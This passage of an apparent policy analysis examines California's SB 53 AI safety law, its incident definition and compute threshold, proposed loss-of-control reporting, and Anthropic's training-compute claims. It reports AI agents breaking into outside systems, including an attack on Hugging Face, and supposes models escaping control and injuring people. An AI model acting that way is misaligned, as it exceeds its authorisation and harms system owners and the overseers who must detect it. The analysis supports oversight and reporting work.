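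The compute threshold and the definition of harm therefore create separate gaps. The table applies the threshold and the definition to hypothetical events, assuming that none involves deception and that a wider definition would cover break-ins that hurt nobody.

| Event | SB 53 now | Wider definition only | Threshold of 10^25 only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations enters an outside system and hurts nobody | Exempt | Report | Exempt | Report |
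| A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations does the same | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Report |
| A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations escapes control and injures someone | Exempt | Exempt | Report | Report |

The real break-ins resemble one of the first two rows of the table, but the models' training compute is secret, so we can't tell which. Unless the deception provision applied, the definition of harm alone exempted the break-ins from reporting. Lowering the compute threshold would not have led to a report by itself, and widening the definition of harm would have led to one only if the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations.

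### The Carnegie assessment

On 10 November the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, published *Trust but Verify*, an assessment of SB 53 by 13 authors led by Scott Singer (Ziosi, 2026). The paper defends the law as a way out of a dilemma. AI changes so quickly that an early rule may entrench a bad policy, but waiting for evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose evidence about those practices. Officials can check this evidence and use it to write better rules later.

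Ziosi and her co-authors accept that California still has to ensure companies report enough about serious incidents. They also identify several choices that will shape the law for years, including which companies it covers and how officials sort incident reports by urgency. They expect incidents to become more frequent and consequential as models improve.

SB 53's incident definition did poorly in 2026 by the law's own standard. The law was meant to produce evidence of events like the break-ins by AI agents, yet much of what the public learned about them came from the victim, the companies' own disclosures and investigators whom the law had not appointed. The law's other duties may still have been useful, since the state may have learned something about these models from the confidential summaries of risk from internal use. Outsiders cannot check this because they cannot see the summaries.

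Several authors moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome after doing their Carnegie work. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic and Michael Chen joined California's Office of Emergency Services, while Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, went to OpenAI. The companies, the regulator and the regulator's advisers are evidently recruiting from the same small group of experts.

### California's proposed changes

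Newsom's September order gave officials until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The state released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the emergency office and four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office under Biden, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield.

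The report's most direct response to the break-ins is a proposal to make companies report any loss of control, even if no one is hurt. Wiblin describes this change in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, an episode of a podcast that campaigns for much stricter rules. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. The report also recommends that the state license independent auditors and have the power to order an emergency shutdown.

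SB 53's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so shortening it would not make discovery any faster. If the Hugging Face attack had been reportable and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the company would have had until 4 August to report it under the present deadline and until 22 July under the new one. But the attack had ended on 13 July, a week before either deadline would have begun to run. To shorten that week, the state would need to require companies to monitor their agents more closely, or encourage victims to report attacks quickly.

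The words "loss of control" will also need a careful definition. If a company tells a model to attack a practice network but accidentally connects it to a real one, the model could break into a stranger's computer while following instructions. A lawyer could call this human error rather than loss of control, and might make the same argument about Anthropic's wrongly configured tests. A duty to report whenever a model enters a system without the owner's permission would cover both kinds of incident, and the developer would not have to decide what the model had intended.

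A very broad definition could produce more reports than officials can review properly. Suppose a company's agents perform a million tasks a day and one task in 100,000 involves something the company did not authorise. That is 3,650 cases a year, of which perhaps five involve somebody else's computers. If every case requires a separate report within 48 hours, officials might overlook those five among thousands of minor ones, as Takáts's model of bank reporting predicts. The state could instead require quick reports on the five and a quarterly count of the rest. A sudden rise in that count might warn officials before anyone outside the company was affected.

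#### Who would be covered

Public descriptions of the report differ on its scope. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) advertises "baseline standards for all AI developers". Wiblin describes binding standards for every large frontier company, a much smaller group. Legislators will have to settle the difference, which matters a great deal to a start-up with ten employees.

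Neither the governor's list of main recommendations nor CalMatters' longer list includes a change to the 10^26 threshold. If legislators widen the definition of an incident but keep that threshold for models, they will leave the gap in the second row of the table. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could still break into a hospital's computers without its developer having to tell California.

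The report does recommend another measure of compute. Companies would tell the state every quarter how they divided their computing power, including the share that went to AI research done by AI systems. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. The quarterly figures would reveal activity that a threshold for single training runs misses, such as thousands of small experiments that make the next model more efficient. Wiblin warns that the law would have to define AI research so that companies couldn't just relabel it.

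#### When the changes could take effect

These were still recommendations on 7 December, when the legislature was due to return. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Wiblin notes that a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgent bill could take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but would need a two-thirds majority in both houses. The governor could also call a special session, where a bill would need only a simple majority but would take effect about three months after the session ended.

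Meanwhile, in the week of the report's release, California's attorney general used older laws to sue OpenAI over cyberattacks by the company's agents. A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents that no reporting duty required, but this one came four months after the Hugging Face attack. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a new federal body, President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, asked an official named Emil Michael at its first meeting in October to set up ways of reporting incidents.

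### Anthropic's statement about its training compute

On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability, and that some had used far fewer. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected it to speed up as AI systems did more of the research, even if training runs did not grow much.

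If this is right, SB 53's compute threshold was out of date in its first year. The threshold affects more than incident reporting. National Law Review's *Client Alert* (2026) explains that a large developer must publish a report on a new frontier model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessments before releasing it. Anthropic would have had no such duty under SB 53 for most of its 2026 models. The gap is easy to overlook because Anthropic publishes long safety reports anyway, but another developer with equally efficient methods might publish nothing.

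Public estimates could not explain why capability kept rising in 2026 while the largest known training run hardly grew. McCandlish's explanation, at least for Anthropic, is that the company mostly made better models without passing 10^26.

Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the claim. McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not say how the company had counted. Including the computing used to generate synthetic data could push a model near the threshold over it. The claim also makes Anthropic, which was going public in November, look good to investors, who like to hear that a company needs less computing than they thought. But a company selling shares takes a serious legal risk if it misleads investors, and McCandlish was using the figure to argue for a rule that would cover more of Anthropic's models.

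Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and Anthropic's chief scientist, gave the same figure on the same day, though this is not independent confirmation. He also gave useful evidence on a related measure. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* describes his reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed limiting the speed of AI development by a model's pre-training loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first phase of training, so lower is better. Kaplan compared it with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

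| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, yet their scores differ by 22 points. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan attributes such differences to reinforcement learning after pre-training. His figures are strong evidence against Heim and Koessler's suggestion that a compute threshold should count only pre-training. They are weaker evidence against California's method, which also counts reinforcement learning, though a developer can transform a model with reinforcement learning that adds little to the total compute.

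McCandlish also cited the Hugging Face attack as an example. According to IT之家, he said the incident had escaped regulation because the rules relied on the 10^26 threshold. This is doubtful, because OpenAI's agents carried out the attack and may have run on a model above 10^26. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures. SB 53's definition of harm would probably have excluded the attack whether or not the model was above the threshold.

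### The proposal to lower the threshold to 10^25

Anthropic had called the threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53. McCandlish said that the company had recommended 10^25 for models from large developers since June 2026. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believed that its training was more efficient. If a rival needs 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that Anthropic can train with 6 × 10^25, the rival's model is already above the current threshold, and the change would bring only Anthropic's under regulation.

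On 17 October David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, objected to a safety bill that he said Anthropic had written and was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of his post, headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if Congress confined them to true frontier companies. He said the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

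His question was fair in October, because the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations covers many models that are behind the frontier. The largest known training run had used about 5 × 10^26 operations, 50 times the threshold, and Epoch AI had counted 33 models above 10^25 by mid-2025. McCandlish's later statement weakens the objection, because it means that a developer with good methods can reach the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a threshold of 10^26 apparently misses some frontier models.

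Whether the bill would burden start-ups depends mostly on its financial conditions. At the chip prices used earlier, 10^25 operations cost about $12.6 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But the framework Anthropic published in June would apply only to developers with annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. 24/7 Wall St. mentions no such condition in its account of the bill. The table shows how such a condition would affect four invented companies.

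| Company | SB 53's heavier duties | 10^25 alone | 10^25 with the June conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a model at 2 × 10^25, $30 million in revenue and an $80 million research budget | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| New laboratory with a model at 8 × 10^25, no revenue and a $1.5 billion research budget | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Software company with a model at 1.5 × 10^25 and $600 million in AI revenue | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
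| Efficient laboratory with a model at 8 × 10^24 and $2 billion in AI revenue | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

Under the June conditions, Sacks's objection fails for the start-up. The software company supports it better, because it is well behind the frontier but would still be regulated. He is also partly right to say "eventually", because a revenue threshold that Congress never adjusts will cover more companies as prices rise and the industry grows, just as the $10,000 threshold for cash reports came to cover transactions of smaller real value. "Most of Silicon Valley" still looks like an exaggeration, because most technology companies buy access to someone else's model or modify one using little compute. They would be covered only if the bill counted the original developer's compute as theirs.

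The right threshold also depends on how heavy the duties are. In *AI #173*, the newsletter writer thezvi called the obligations in Anthropic's June framework "not ambitious". If the bill mainly requires companies to report and to publish their safety plans, a low threshold does limited harm to a company it covers unnecessarily. If Congress added licences or compulsory shutdown systems, it would have a stronger reason to raise the threshold or give the software company lighter duties.

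The fourth company is a problem for Anthropic's proposal. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer that needs 5 × 10^25 operations for a model today could match it in about 18 months with fewer than 10^25. McCandlish said that some of the 2026 models were already well below 10^26, so a threshold of 10^25 might not last much longer than the one it replaced. Congress could set the threshold even lower, for instance at 10^24, without burdening small firms, as long as the financial conditions protected them. Large companies would then have to report on more harmless models, and officials would have more reports to read.
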